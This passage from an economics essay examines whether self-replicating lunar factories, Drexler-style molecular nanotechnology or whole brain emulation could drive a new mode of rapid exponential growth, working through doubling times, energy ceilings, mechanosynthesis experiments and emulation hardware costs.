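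The model's growth rate depends mostly on how fast machines can make their own weight in parts. The 3D printers of the time made 0.1 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that speed, a generation of machines could need ten years to produce the next. Metzger and colleagues therefore assumed about 0.5 kilograms an hour in their main case, and suggested casting parts in moulds to go faster. They also considered the extreme case where nearly all the equipment is printers. A 300-kilogram printer making 0.1 kilograms an hour 70 percent of the time would take about six months to print its own weight. The paper gives three months, which doesn't match its own figures. The cost estimate covers launches to low orbit, but not developing the technology or paying the remote operators.

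| Plan | Equipment sent at first | Doubling time | Later supplies from Earth | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space colonies, 1974–76 | Mass driver, lunar outpost and construction station | 6 years | Carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen | Most of it |
| Lunar and orbital workshops, 1980 | 107 tons | 90 days | About 10% of each copy | Remote control and repairs |
| NASA lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tons | 1 working year, or 2 calendar years | None if fully closed, otherwise 4–10% | None if fully autonomous |
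| Lunar bootstrapping, 2013 | 7.7 tons, rising to 12 or 41 in total | About 8 months once established | Electronics, falling to none | Remote control, falling to almost none |

The eight months in the last row follow from the authors' assumption that the finished industry could triple every year.

### How long a small factory takes to matter

The steel now in use around the world weighs roughly 30 billion tons, or nearly four tons per person. To reach that mass, a 100-ton factory would have to grow to about 300 million times its starting mass. Since 2²⁸ is about 268 million, this takes just over 28 doublings.

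A lunar industry that doubled every year would match Earth's steel in about 28 years. It would take 56 years at NASA's rate of one doubling every two years, and only seven at O'Neill's rate of one every 90 days. Starting with a seed ten times heavier would save little more than three doublings. The space economy would be negligible for nearly all of this time, since three doublings before the end it would still be only an eighth of its final size.

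To reach that size, the factory would have to keep doubling at the same rate as it grew from one experimental plant to an industry on the scale of Earth's. Only three more doublings would then bring it to about 3 billion factories, which Freitas and Gilbreath's team calculated would cover the entire Moon.

### A higher ceiling is not a faster rate

Space has far more energy and material than Earth, and this is the best argument for eventually moving industry there.

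People currently use about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If each unit of output always took the same amount of energy, and solar power were the only source, the world economy could grow 6,000-fold, or between 12 and 13 doublings, before it used all of that sunlight. That growth would take about 190 years if the economy doubled every 15 years, and about a year if it doubled every month.

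The practical limit on Earth is lower, because nobody would want to cover every ocean, farm and forest with solar panels, but output can grow faster than energy use if production becomes more efficient. When growth is fast, neither correction much changes how soon it reaches the limit. Using only 1 percent of the sunlight would bring the limit six to seven doublings closer, or about half a year at one doubling per month.

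The Sun's total output is about 3 billion times what Earth absorbs, so collecting all of it would allow almost 32 further doublings. But the growth rate of an AK economy, g = sA − d, does not depend on this limit. A higher limit would let the economy grow at the same rate for longer, just as a larger dish gives bacteria more space without making them divide faster.

In a 1974 article, O'Neill calculated that space could support at least 20,000 times as many people as were then alive. He assumed that population would keep doubling every 35 years, as it was at the time, and found that it would reach this limit in a little over 500 years. In his calculation, moving into space raised the limit on population without increasing its growth rate.

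Space could still affect the growth rate in two ways. If a shortage of land, energy or places to put waste were slowing the economy, using space to relieve it would let growth recover. Space may also be a better place for some kinds of capital. A solar panel in permanent sunlight collects several times as much energy as the same panel on the ground, so it would take less time to generate the energy used to make it. But the factories that make panels would have to work at least as well in space as on Earth, and their designers have so far had to allow for poor alloys, long nights and missing elements.

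### Distance

Distance matters more as growth gets faster. The most fuel-efficient route to Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, takes about 15 months. If the economy doubles every 15 years, it grows by only about 6 percent while a shipment is on its way. If it doubles every month, it grows more than 30,000-fold. An investor would then send machines to Ceres only if they were worth tens of thousands of times more there than machines used at home. So a very fast-growing economy would have little reason to expand further into space until it had filled the space nearby.

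Freitas and Gilbreath's team found a version of this problem when studying self-replicating factories on the Moon. In a flat field of factories, new ones soon surround the old ones, which then have nowhere to put their copies. If only the factories on the edge can reproduce, the number of factories grows with the square of time. Better transport from the middle to the edge can delay this.

No transport is faster than light, so an economy expanding into space can at most reach a volume that grows with the cube of time. After 100 years of spreading in all directions at the speed of light, it would need another 26 years to double that volume, and after 1,000 years another 260. Exponential growth needs a constant doubling time, so space industry could not sustain it forever.

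If the economy's energy use doubled every month from 20 terawatts, it would reach the Sun's entire output after about 44 months. That is less than the 50 months a radio signal takes to reach the nearest star.

Metzger and colleagues suggest that a robotic industry in the asteroid belt could grow to a million times the size of the US economy within a few decades. They measure the economy by its energy use, so an industry that size would need about 26 times the power Earth absorbs from sunlight. The Sun gives out far more than that, so the claim doesn't break any physical limit. But the industry would need collectors much larger than a planet, and it would have to build them while tripling in size every year.

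### What companies have flown and what they have announced

Launch has become much cheaper since Metzger's team wrote their paper. They gave a typical price of $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit and said SpaceX expected to charge $1,500 to $2,400 on its planned heavy rocket, which first flew in 2018.

By early 2026, companies were promoting space mainly as a place to put computers. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor normally used in data centres on the ground. That month Google also announced Project Suncatcher, with plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. Google estimated that launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, another drop of roughly tenfold. It estimated that launching and running an orbital data centre could then cost about as much as the energy for one on Earth.

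SpaceX proposed going much further. In January 2026 it asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. The next month it bought the AI company xAI. Elon Musk, who ran both companies, wrote at the time that launching a million tons of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity annually. He also proposed factories on the Moon that would build satellites from local materials and launch them with a mass driver, much as O'Neill had suggested half a century earlier.

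Cooling is one of the engineering difficulties, because space has no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator at 60°C that gives off heat from both sides loses about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiators and at least three square kilometres of solar panels. This is possible in principle, but the extra weight makes cheap launch even more important.

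Even if all of it worked, a data centre built on Earth and launched into orbit would still be a product of Earth's factories. Adding a hundred gigawatts every year, half a percent of the power people use now, would be linear growth rather than exponential. Musk's lunar factories would be space industry in the full sense, because they could in principle make more factories.

Very little of that kind of industry exists. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere of Mars. O'Neill's first lunar plant was supposed to make 24 tons in three months. The rocket company Blue Origin said in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil, but it did so in a laboratory on Earth. Nobody has yet made a machine part from lunar soil on the Moon, let alone a machine that makes other machines.

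### What would let space lead

To start a new growth mode, space industry would have to make nearly all of its own parts, including its chips, or its growth would depend on deliveries from Earth. It would also need machines to do the work of miners, technicians and engineers with very little human help. O'Neill could plan on people doing much of this work only because he accepted a doubling every six years.

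But machines like these would be just as useful on Earth, where air, water, roads, ports and billions of tons of equipment are already available. This is a more serious problem for space industry than its small share of today's spending.

Suppose such machines let Earth's economy double every year and a 100-ton lunar factory double every six months. After twelve and a half years, Earth's economy would be about 6,000 times its present size and would be using all the sunlight the planet absorbs. The lunar industry would have doubled 25 times and would weigh a little over 3 billion tons, about a tenth of the steel in use today. Growth could then continue in space, but the new growth mode would have begun on Earth.

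Space industry could drive the next growth mode if factories in space copied themselves many times faster than factories on Earth, but no one has given a good reason to expect that. It could also do so if people refused to allow such fast growth on Earth. O'Neill hoped to move nearly all industry off Earth within a century to protect the biosphere, and a government might well forbid factories that double every few months near a city while permitting them on the Moon. Industry would then grow in space for political reasons, but its growth would still depend on the machines that replaced the workers.

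## Could molecular nanotechnology do it?

Drexler's replicator would double every 17 minutes, thousands of times faster than any of the lunar factories. In the AK formula, g = sA − d, nanotechnology would raise A enormously, because its machines would produce their own weight in hours. It would not obviously provide designers, nurses or managers. Whether it could start a growth mode therefore depends on whether such machines can exist and on what they would do for an economy that still needed human workers.

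### Building with positioned molecules

Chemists ordinarily mix molecules and rely on random collisions to bring the right ones together. Drexler proposed using a machine to carry a reactive molecule to a chosen place and press it there until it bonds. Freitas and Merkle call this mechanosynthesis, because physical force provides any energy the reaction needs. When the machine pulls its tool away, the molecule stays behind if its new bond is stronger than its bond to the tool. The machine then reloads the tool and moves to the next position.

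In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called such a machine an assembler. The passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce describes a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, and conveyors bring in fuel and groups of atoms. The whole assembler has about a million atoms and perhaps ten thousand moving parts.

Drexler reasoned that the arm could move back and forth fifty million times as often as a human arm because it is fifty million times shorter. At a million movements a second, it would be as sluggish as a person moving an arm about once a minute. He also pointed out that some enzymes already process almost a million molecules per second.

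An assembler can't copy itself without a tape reader, machinery to process raw chemicals, a simple computer, and extra arms to hold the work. Drexler estimated that all of this would take fewer than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a margin for error. The 17-minute copying time is based on the billion-atom figure.

After ten hours, the 69 billion replicators in Drexler's example would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams if they were mostly carbon. They would reach a ton after 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but added that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before.

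### From replicators to factories

In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed a factory whose machines stay fixed in place. It uses what Freitas and Merkle call convergent assembly, in which the smallest machines join molecules into tiny blocks, larger machines join those into bigger blocks, and so on up to the finished product. If each machine joined a thousand pieces, ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to a car. Larger machines move more slowly but handle much heavier blocks, so every level can keep up with the one below. The book's example factory would turn small organic molecules into a one-kilogram product, about 20 centimetres across, in roughly an hour.

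Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in 2004 that manufacturers would have no reason to build free-roaming replicators. Such a replicator has to carry its own computer and chemical plant and find its own fuel, while a factory can get instructions, power, cooling and purified chemicals from outside. The factory can still make parts for another factory, and a one-kilogram factory could produce its own weight in an hour.

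The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote the field, describes a 2005 film he made with John Burch about a desktop nanofactory. The example product is a laptop with a billion processors, and the institute expects complex products to take hours or days to make. Building the first nanofactory would require a long series of cruder tools, each helping to make the next.

### What stops the doubling

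Suppose building a kilogram of replicators takes 50 megajoules, roughly the electricity a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium. Each kilogram of replicators then needs 50 kilowatts to double in 1,000 seconds. The table shows how soon a population that has reached one ton would run into limits at that speed.

| Total mass | Time after the first ton | What the next doubling would require |
|---|---|---|
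| 13,000 tons | just under 4 hours | Feedstock as fast as the world now makes plastic |
| 400,000 tons | about 5 hours | All the power people now use |
| 2.4 billion tons | just under 9 hours | All the sunlight the Earth absorbs |

Even the last of these masses is less than a tenth of the steel in use today, so a 17-minute doubling time can't last long enough to matter to the world economy, whatever the machines are like.

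Sunlight would allow slower doublings. Averaged over day and night, a square metre of ground in a sunny place receives about 200 watts, and a collector might turn 40 watts into useful power. If the collector weighs a kilogram per square metre, it needs two weeks to gather the energy to build its own weight. If it is as light as office paper, it needs 28 hours. To do it in 1,000 seconds, it would have to be less than a micrometre thick. Nanotechnology might be good at making very thin, light equipment, so energy alone doesn't rule out doubling times of days or weeks.

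Waste heat is a problem for anything compact. If a tenth of the 50 kilowatts turned into heat, a kilogram of replicators could bring a kilogram of water to the boil in about a minute. A factory that took an hour to make its own weight would give off only about 1.4 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater.

A nanofactory that needs purified chemicals can also double only as fast as the chemical industry that supplies it, unless it can make the chemical plants as well. Bacteria copy themselves quickly, but Szabo points out in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that they depend on a whole food web. He suggests that the simplest truly self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, and that there is probably a trade-off between generality and speed.

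Errors are harder to put a limit on. A replicator that places a billion atoms one at a time must fail less than seven times in ten billion attempts to have an even chance of making a perfect copy. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes the same difficulty for self-assembling structures, where the chance of a critical error grows with the number of parts until hardly any product works. A factory can do better by testing small blocks before joining them. If one placement in 100,000 fails, 99 percent of thousand-atom blocks will be perfect, and the factory can discard the rest if it can identify them.

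Precise positioning also slows replication. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall described a slower replicator, with its arm geared down to make very small movements and stay steady. The arm makes a million movements per second, but his figures imply that each deposition takes ten thousand of them. He estimated that one copy takes 10¹¹ movements, or about 28 hours. Reaching his target of 10²⁰ depositions per second takes 60 generations, or 69 days. If each deposition adds one carbon atom, the entire population then makes about seven grams an hour. Hall thought that machines each built for a single operation could be a tenth as complex as a robot arm.

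Someone also has to design all of this, including the order in which the arm places every atom. Szabo suspects that there may be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that can copy itself in practice. If a workable design exists, people have to find it only once, so the design work would delay the first replicator but not slow later copies. Every new kind of product would still need its own design.

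### What living things prove

A bacterium such as *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. Even without its water, it contains tens of billions of atoms, many more than Drexler's replicator. So molecular machinery can copy itself in about the time he proposed.

Living things also cope with errors. Cells proofread their DNA as they copy it and make only about one mistake per billion letters. They make proteins much less accurately, with an error in perhaps one of every few thousand building blocks, and survive because most faulty proteins do little harm. Drexler's machines might tolerate faults in the same way, although a missing atom may do more harm to a stiff gear than a small fault does to a flexible protein.

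More complicated organisms take longer. The total weight of a well-fed fruit fly population can double in one to three days, and that of a rat population in about six weeks. Duckweeds, which are some of the smallest plants, double in a couple of days on sunlight, water and dissolved minerals. This is fairly good evidence that solar-powered replicators could double as quickly.

But organisms that multiply fast in good conditions have never made the world economy grow at the same rate. One bacterium that kept dividing every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in 44 hours, just as Drexler's replicators would. For thousands of years, brewers have used yeast that doubles in a few hours, but the brewing industry doesn't grow that fast, because it also needs barley, tanks, lorries and customers.

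Organisms also make a narrow range of products, mostly more of themselves. A tree can make wood but not steel, and no organism makes a microchip or a solar panel. For the economy to grow as fast as yeast, its replicators would have to make everything that production requires. Biology shows that fast replication is possible, but not that one machine can combine the speed of a bacterium with the product range of an industrial economy.

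### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could never work. A reaction depends on the motion of many atoms around the new bond, so he thought an assembler would need many arms to control them all. He argued that these arms would be too thick to fit, and that an atom might bond to an arm and not come off.

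He added that a single assembler placing a billion atoms per second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Drexler would have agreed, which is why his plan always relied on enormous numbers of machines working in parallel.

Drexler and several colleagues replied that a tool would hold one reactive molecule, while the solid structure around the target would keep most of the other atoms in place. They said he had never proposed gripping every atom with a separate finger. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's statement in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Drexler also pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from a coded tape.

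In their last exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes need water, and asked how machines that worked in water could make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither water nor enzymes, and would instead move reactive molecules into position mechanically. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended.

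Smalley was wrong about enzymes, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents. His claim that assemblers were impossible was also much stronger than his arguments supported. In the year of that last exchange, a Japanese group used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back. But it was reasonable of him to doubt that molecules could be made to react as one wants, and Drexler could answer only with calculations.

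In 2006 the National Research Council examined Drexler's proposal as part of a review of the American government's nanotechnology programme. It accepted that one could calculate what such factories might do, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions they would manage, or how quickly, efficiently and accurately. It neither endorsed nor rejected the proposal, and recommended funding researchers who could test the models by experiment. Laboratories took almost two more decades to produce much of the relevant data.

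### Eighteen carbon atoms

The most direct tests so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, Drexler's long-time allies. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes how to pull a chosen hydrogen atom off a silicon surface with a specially made molecule. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., May 2026) reports using similar molecules to add carbon.

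A scanning tunnelling microscope normally examines a surface with a sharp tip. The company turns this arrangement upside down. Tall molecules stand on a silicon surface, and the researchers build on a flat silicon chip that hangs above them. Each molecule acts as both a microscope tip and a tool, and carries two carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom.

The researchers cover the chip with hydrogen so that it won't react in the wrong places, then remove two hydrogen atoms where they want to build. They knock the iodine off a molecule, line the molecule up with the gap and switch off the voltage. Then they repeatedly move the chip towards the molecule and away again, going 50 picometres closer each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair, and take an image after each approach. Eventually the carbon pair bonds to the chip and breaks off the molecule. For the next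 pair, they move to a fresh molecule.

All of this happens in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The largest pattern is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Cowie and colleagues also built upwards from the surface by attaching new pairs to ones already on the chip.

A month later, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, reported what happens on bare silicon.

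| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a first carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Placing a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extending one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extending the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Leaving a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Removing a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

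The 54 percent is a measure of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. On bare silicon, the tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead of leaving its carbon behind. Covering the chip with hydrogen almost eliminated this. To remove silicon deliberately, Blue and colleagues replaced a single germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The modified tool worked every time, including 100 times at a somewhat less extreme 77 degrees above absolute zero. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. Chemists therefore seem able to design around stickiness, at least for these reactions.

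The results are still very far from a replicator. Multiplying the first four rates gives a 70 percent chance of completing all four steps without a mistake. At 97 percent per step, the chance of making no mistakes falls below half after 23 steps. Even 163 successes without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 2 percent. A replicator with no error correction needs fewer than one failure per billion.

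Outsiders also have reason to be a little cautious about the results. They come from preprints, the company has filed patents on parts of the work, and Blue and colleagues do not make the underlying data public. Other laboratories have not yet shown that they can repeat the work.

An experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States gives a better idea of how fast molecules can be positioned. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September that an AI system there can manipulate individual molecules. According to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, the system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb pattern on copper in about 900 operations, which took more than 25 hours. Each move took about a minute, and a person sometimes had to repair the tip that pushed the molecules.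 The system only slid molecules across a surface, which is easier than mechanosynthesis. At one atom per minute, placing the billion atoms of Drexler's replicator would take about 1,900 years.

Self-assembly can make much larger structures. In DNA origami, researchers choose DNA strands that fold each other into a planned shape. A typical structure contains roughly half a million atoms, and billions of copies form at once in a test tube. But the structures are soft, and their parts find their places by chance collisions in water. Dam reports in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (2026) that stability, scale and manufacturing still limit the use of DNA origami. As Drexler has suggested, DNA machines might one day help build stiffer machines, but they can't yet make a factory.

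### If the factories worked

A machine that could make almost any object would cheapen houses, hospital scanners, power stations and lorries as well as manufacturing capital, and it would replace many of the people who now make things. Hanson's objection that even perfect nanofactories would only cheapen manufacturing capital is therefore too narrow.

Suppose, generously, that nanotechnology made all physical goods free, and that goods had accounted for a quarter of the economy's costs and services for the rest. Output would rise by a third if people need goods and services in fixed proportions, or by 78 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Those gains equal eight to sixteen years of growth at the average rate from 2000 to 2019. After that, services such as nursing, law and teaching would again limit growth.

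This leaves out what service workers could do with better equipment. Hall's estimate supports a stronger reply to Hanson, because if machines can copy themselves in 28 hours, every kind of equipment could become very cheap. If the cost of all capital fell a thousandfold over twenty years, the same reasoning that gave a 3.2-fold gain for capital ten times cheaper implies that output would eventually grow about 32-fold. That is five doublings, or one every four years if saving kept up, which would look very much like a new growth mode while it lasted.

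It would end when equipment cost little more than the energy, land and raw materials needed to make it. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so five would be fewer than in any of them. The calculation also assumes equipment can replace workers fairly easily. If it can't, the gain would be far smaller.

Nanofactories could speed up invention. Freitas and Merkle argue that investors would have little reason to pay skilled people to operate a seed factory remotely for 2 to 20 years while it grew, since it might be almost obsolete by the time it was ready. With a replicator that copied itself in 1,000 seconds, engineers could build and test a new design almost immediately. (Freitas and Merkle say a millionfold increase would take about two and a half days, but that is only about twenty doublings, which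 would take less than six hours at that speed.) Faster testing would certainly help, and growth might stay higher for a long time, but people would still have to think of the designs and decide what the tests meant. Software companies can already copy their products almost for free, and they still grow by hiring programmers.

*Next Big Thing* (2005) is Mike Treder's reply to Hanson's essay on growth modes. Treder, director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, agreed that machines which replaced human labour would probably drive the next mode. He said this fitted the Center's expectation of a new industrial revolution, driven by a blend of machines, robotics and "supercomputer intelligence". That forecast combines nanotechnology with machine intelligence, so it doesn't conflict with Hanson's claim that nanotechnology alone would not be enough.

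Nanotechnology could still help start a growth mode indirectly. A desktop computer with a billion processors would make it much cheaper to run AI or a brain emulation, which could lead to machines that do nearly all human work. But the doubling would still depend on those machines, and they might arrive first by other means.

Nanotechnology would probably bring a one-time gain in output, possibly a huge one that took decades to complete, but it could make growth far faster if combined with a substitute for human labour. A monthly doubling needs capital that pays for itself within about six weeks, and today's factories, mines and power stations together take years. Equipment that could copy itself in 28 hours, or even in two weeks, would easily be fast enough, which is why some writers expect nanotechnology to be the last stage of an expansion that AI begins.

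## Could brain emulation do it?

Brain emulation would supply the workers that space industry and molecular nanotechnology would still need. A computer running a model of an engineer's brain could do her thinking, and a company with enough computers could run a thousand copies of her. If such copies were cheap and could do nearly every job, they would remove the main obstacle to an AK economy. It is uncertain whether anyone can build an emulation, what it would cost to run, and whether other kinds of AI will do the same work first.

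### What the roadmap asks for

In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on how to emulate a human brain. The resulting roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), sets out three requirements.

The first is a scan that shows every neuron and synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the workshop's experts thought a scanner would need to pick out details of 5 nanometres. Technicians would preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.

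Second, emulation needs a model of how each type of cell responds to its inputs. Software has to trace every neuron from slice to slice, identify its type and its synapses, and estimate from its appearance how it behaved when alive. Third, a computer has to store the model and run it at a useful speed. Writing in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected scanners and computers to be good enough within a few decades, but thought the cell models might well take longer.

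The plan also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that a model of the brain can ignore everything below a certain size. Software can imitate a computer by tracking its ones and zeros, without modelling the electric currents in its chips, because small changes in current don't change the bits. Turbulent water can't be simplified this way, because tiny eddies affect large ones. If the brain is like turbulence in this respect, emulation is probably infeasible.

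In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought a model would need the level of detail in one of the first three rows below.

| What the model tracks | Memory, in terabytes | Calculations per second | Year when $1 million buys the processing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
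| Chemical concentrations in each part as well | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| Proteins and the states of their complexes as well | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052 to 2100 |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

The earlier year in each pair is based on how fast processing had been getting cheaper for supercomputers, and the later year is based on the slower trend for ordinary computers. With a budget of $1 billion, the dates are 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one. For the first row, that gives 2008 or 2023. The supercomputer Frontier, in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022 and cost about $600 million, so the slower trend has been about right. On that trend, a billion-dollar machine could run the model in the second row in about 2049. AI chips can do many more calculations per second with less precise numbers, and that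 lower precision might be good enough for emulating a brain.

### One scan, many workers

Hanson worked out the economics in the magazine Extropy (1994). Suppose a contract lawyer exists as an emulation, and an investor offers to lend a copy of her the money to buy its brain and body. The copy would start in debt but already know contract law. If she expects it to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living, she may well agree to be copied.

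As long as copies are profitable, people will keep making them until lawyers' wages fall to about the lowest that any willing emulation will accept. There would then be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original lawyers would be out of work, and a large fraction of the rest would be copies of one person. Most people might refuse to live like this, but this could happen even if only a few accepted. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job.

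Emulations would have costs like those of software. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An employer could likewise train a few emulations intensively and copy the best one. Hanson allowed that a mind might no longer learn well after a few hundred years of experience, in which case its owners would go back to a younger backup.

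An emulation's speed would depend on its hardware. The 1994 essay describes a hypothetical person seven millimetres tall who would think and move about 260 times faster than we do and use 16 watts. That design relies on Drexler's nanotechnology and on a brain model that needs only 10¹⁵ instructions per second, a thousandth of the lowest figure in the table. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects typical emulations to run about a thousand times faster than people. Early ones would gain less from speed because they would have to learn from slow human colleagues and manage equipment built for human reflexes.

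Wages would keep falling as hardware got cheaper. Hanson writes in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, in the abstract of his 1998 growth model, that wages could eventually fall as fast as computer prices. Total wealth would rise meanwhile, so people who owned shares or land could grow richer even as their wages disappeared.

Emulation might also increase saving. Hanson argues that emulations who spent their income on new copies and skills would soon outnumber those who spent it on comforts. He also expects interest rates to rise with the speed of the fastest emulations, which would encourage slower people to save. Both effects would raise s in the formula g = sA − d.

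### What a monthly doubling assumes

Hanson's 2008 forecast of a doubling every week to a month extrapolates from earlier growth modes. *The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of about a month, based partly on how quickly factories can make goods worth as much as themselves. Neither estimate comes from anything about brains. For emulations to bring about growth that fast, several things would have to be true:

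- A scan captures enough to reproduce a skilled person's abilities.
- Emulations arrive before other machines that can do the same work more cheaply.
- They can do nearly every job, including physical ones.
- The hardware for one emulation costs far less than a person earns in a year.
- A few capable people agree to be copied and to work for very little, and at least one large country allows it.
- The owners of all this capital reinvest most of what it earns.
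- Mines, power stations and chip factories can reproduce their own value within weeks, and no essential input stays scarce.

Hanson is probably right that the political condition is easier to meet than it looks. A country that banned copying emulations would fall behind one that allowed it, so without a world government a ban might only delay the change. The conditions on reinvestment and factories apply to any machine that replaces workers.

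### What a copy could cost

Suppose an emulation replaces a worker who costs $100,000 a year, and its electricity, cooling and repairs cost $20,000. That leaves $80,000 a year to pay for the hardware. The last column shows what happens if competition from other copies cuts the wage to $40,000 while running costs stay the same.

| Price of the hardware | Payback at a wage of $100,000 | Payback at a wage of $40,000 |
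|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 12.5 years | 50 years |
| $100,000 | 15 months | 5 years |
| $10,000 | 6.5 weeks | 6 months |
| $1,000 | 5 days | 18 days |

A monthly doubling needs a payback time of six weeks or less, even if people reinvest all output. At the higher wage, the hardware can therefore cost no more than about $9,200. Hanson's figure of "thousands or less" for the millionth copy would roughly meet this condition.

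Today's hardware is far from adequate for emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and between 0.3 and 4 million calculations per second. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same rate per neuron it would need at least 1,300 terabytes of memory. The Nvidia processor used for comparison in the report holds 288 gigabytes, so one emulated person would need about 4,500 of them.

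At an assumed $40,000 each, the processors would cost $180 million. If each used two kilowatts including cooling, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost over $6 million a year, sixty times the worker's salary, so the investment would never pay for itself. The processors would have spare calculating power, so if data could travel between them quickly enough, the emulation might think ten times faster than a person. Electricity would then cost about $600,000 for each year of human work, still about six times the worker's salary.

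The hardware would have to become about 20,000 times cheaper to reach $9,200. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of memory a dollar buys had grown tenfold every 4.8 years, and at that rate this would take 21 years. But memory prices have since fallen much more slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom expected 8,000 terabytes to cost $1 million by 2019, and the actual price that year was roughly $30 million.

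Cheap computers would not be enough, either, because emulations would also use buildings, machines and power stations. Suppose each emulation needs $200,000 worth of these, less than the average American worker uses now, and produces $150,000 a year with them before running costs. Even with a $9,200 computer, the whole investment would take about 19 months to pay back. If people reinvested everything, the economy could then double in just over a year. That would be far faster than any growth so far, but the doubling would still take more than ten times as long as Hanson's month.

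### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of mouse

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*. The first for the whole brain of an adult fly appeared in 2024, after 33 person-years of checking and correcting what software had traced.

On 3 September 2026, an international team that included Greg Jefferis's group in Cambridge published a map of a male fly's central nervous system. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the map covers over 166,000 neurons, compared with about 140,000 for the female, and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the first comparison of the two sexes at the level of synapses.

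| Animal | Neurons | Largest map at synaptic resolution |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, but still needs checking |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain |

The cubic millimetre of mouse brain comes from the part that processes vision. The map, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent, of a mouse brain.

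Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion.

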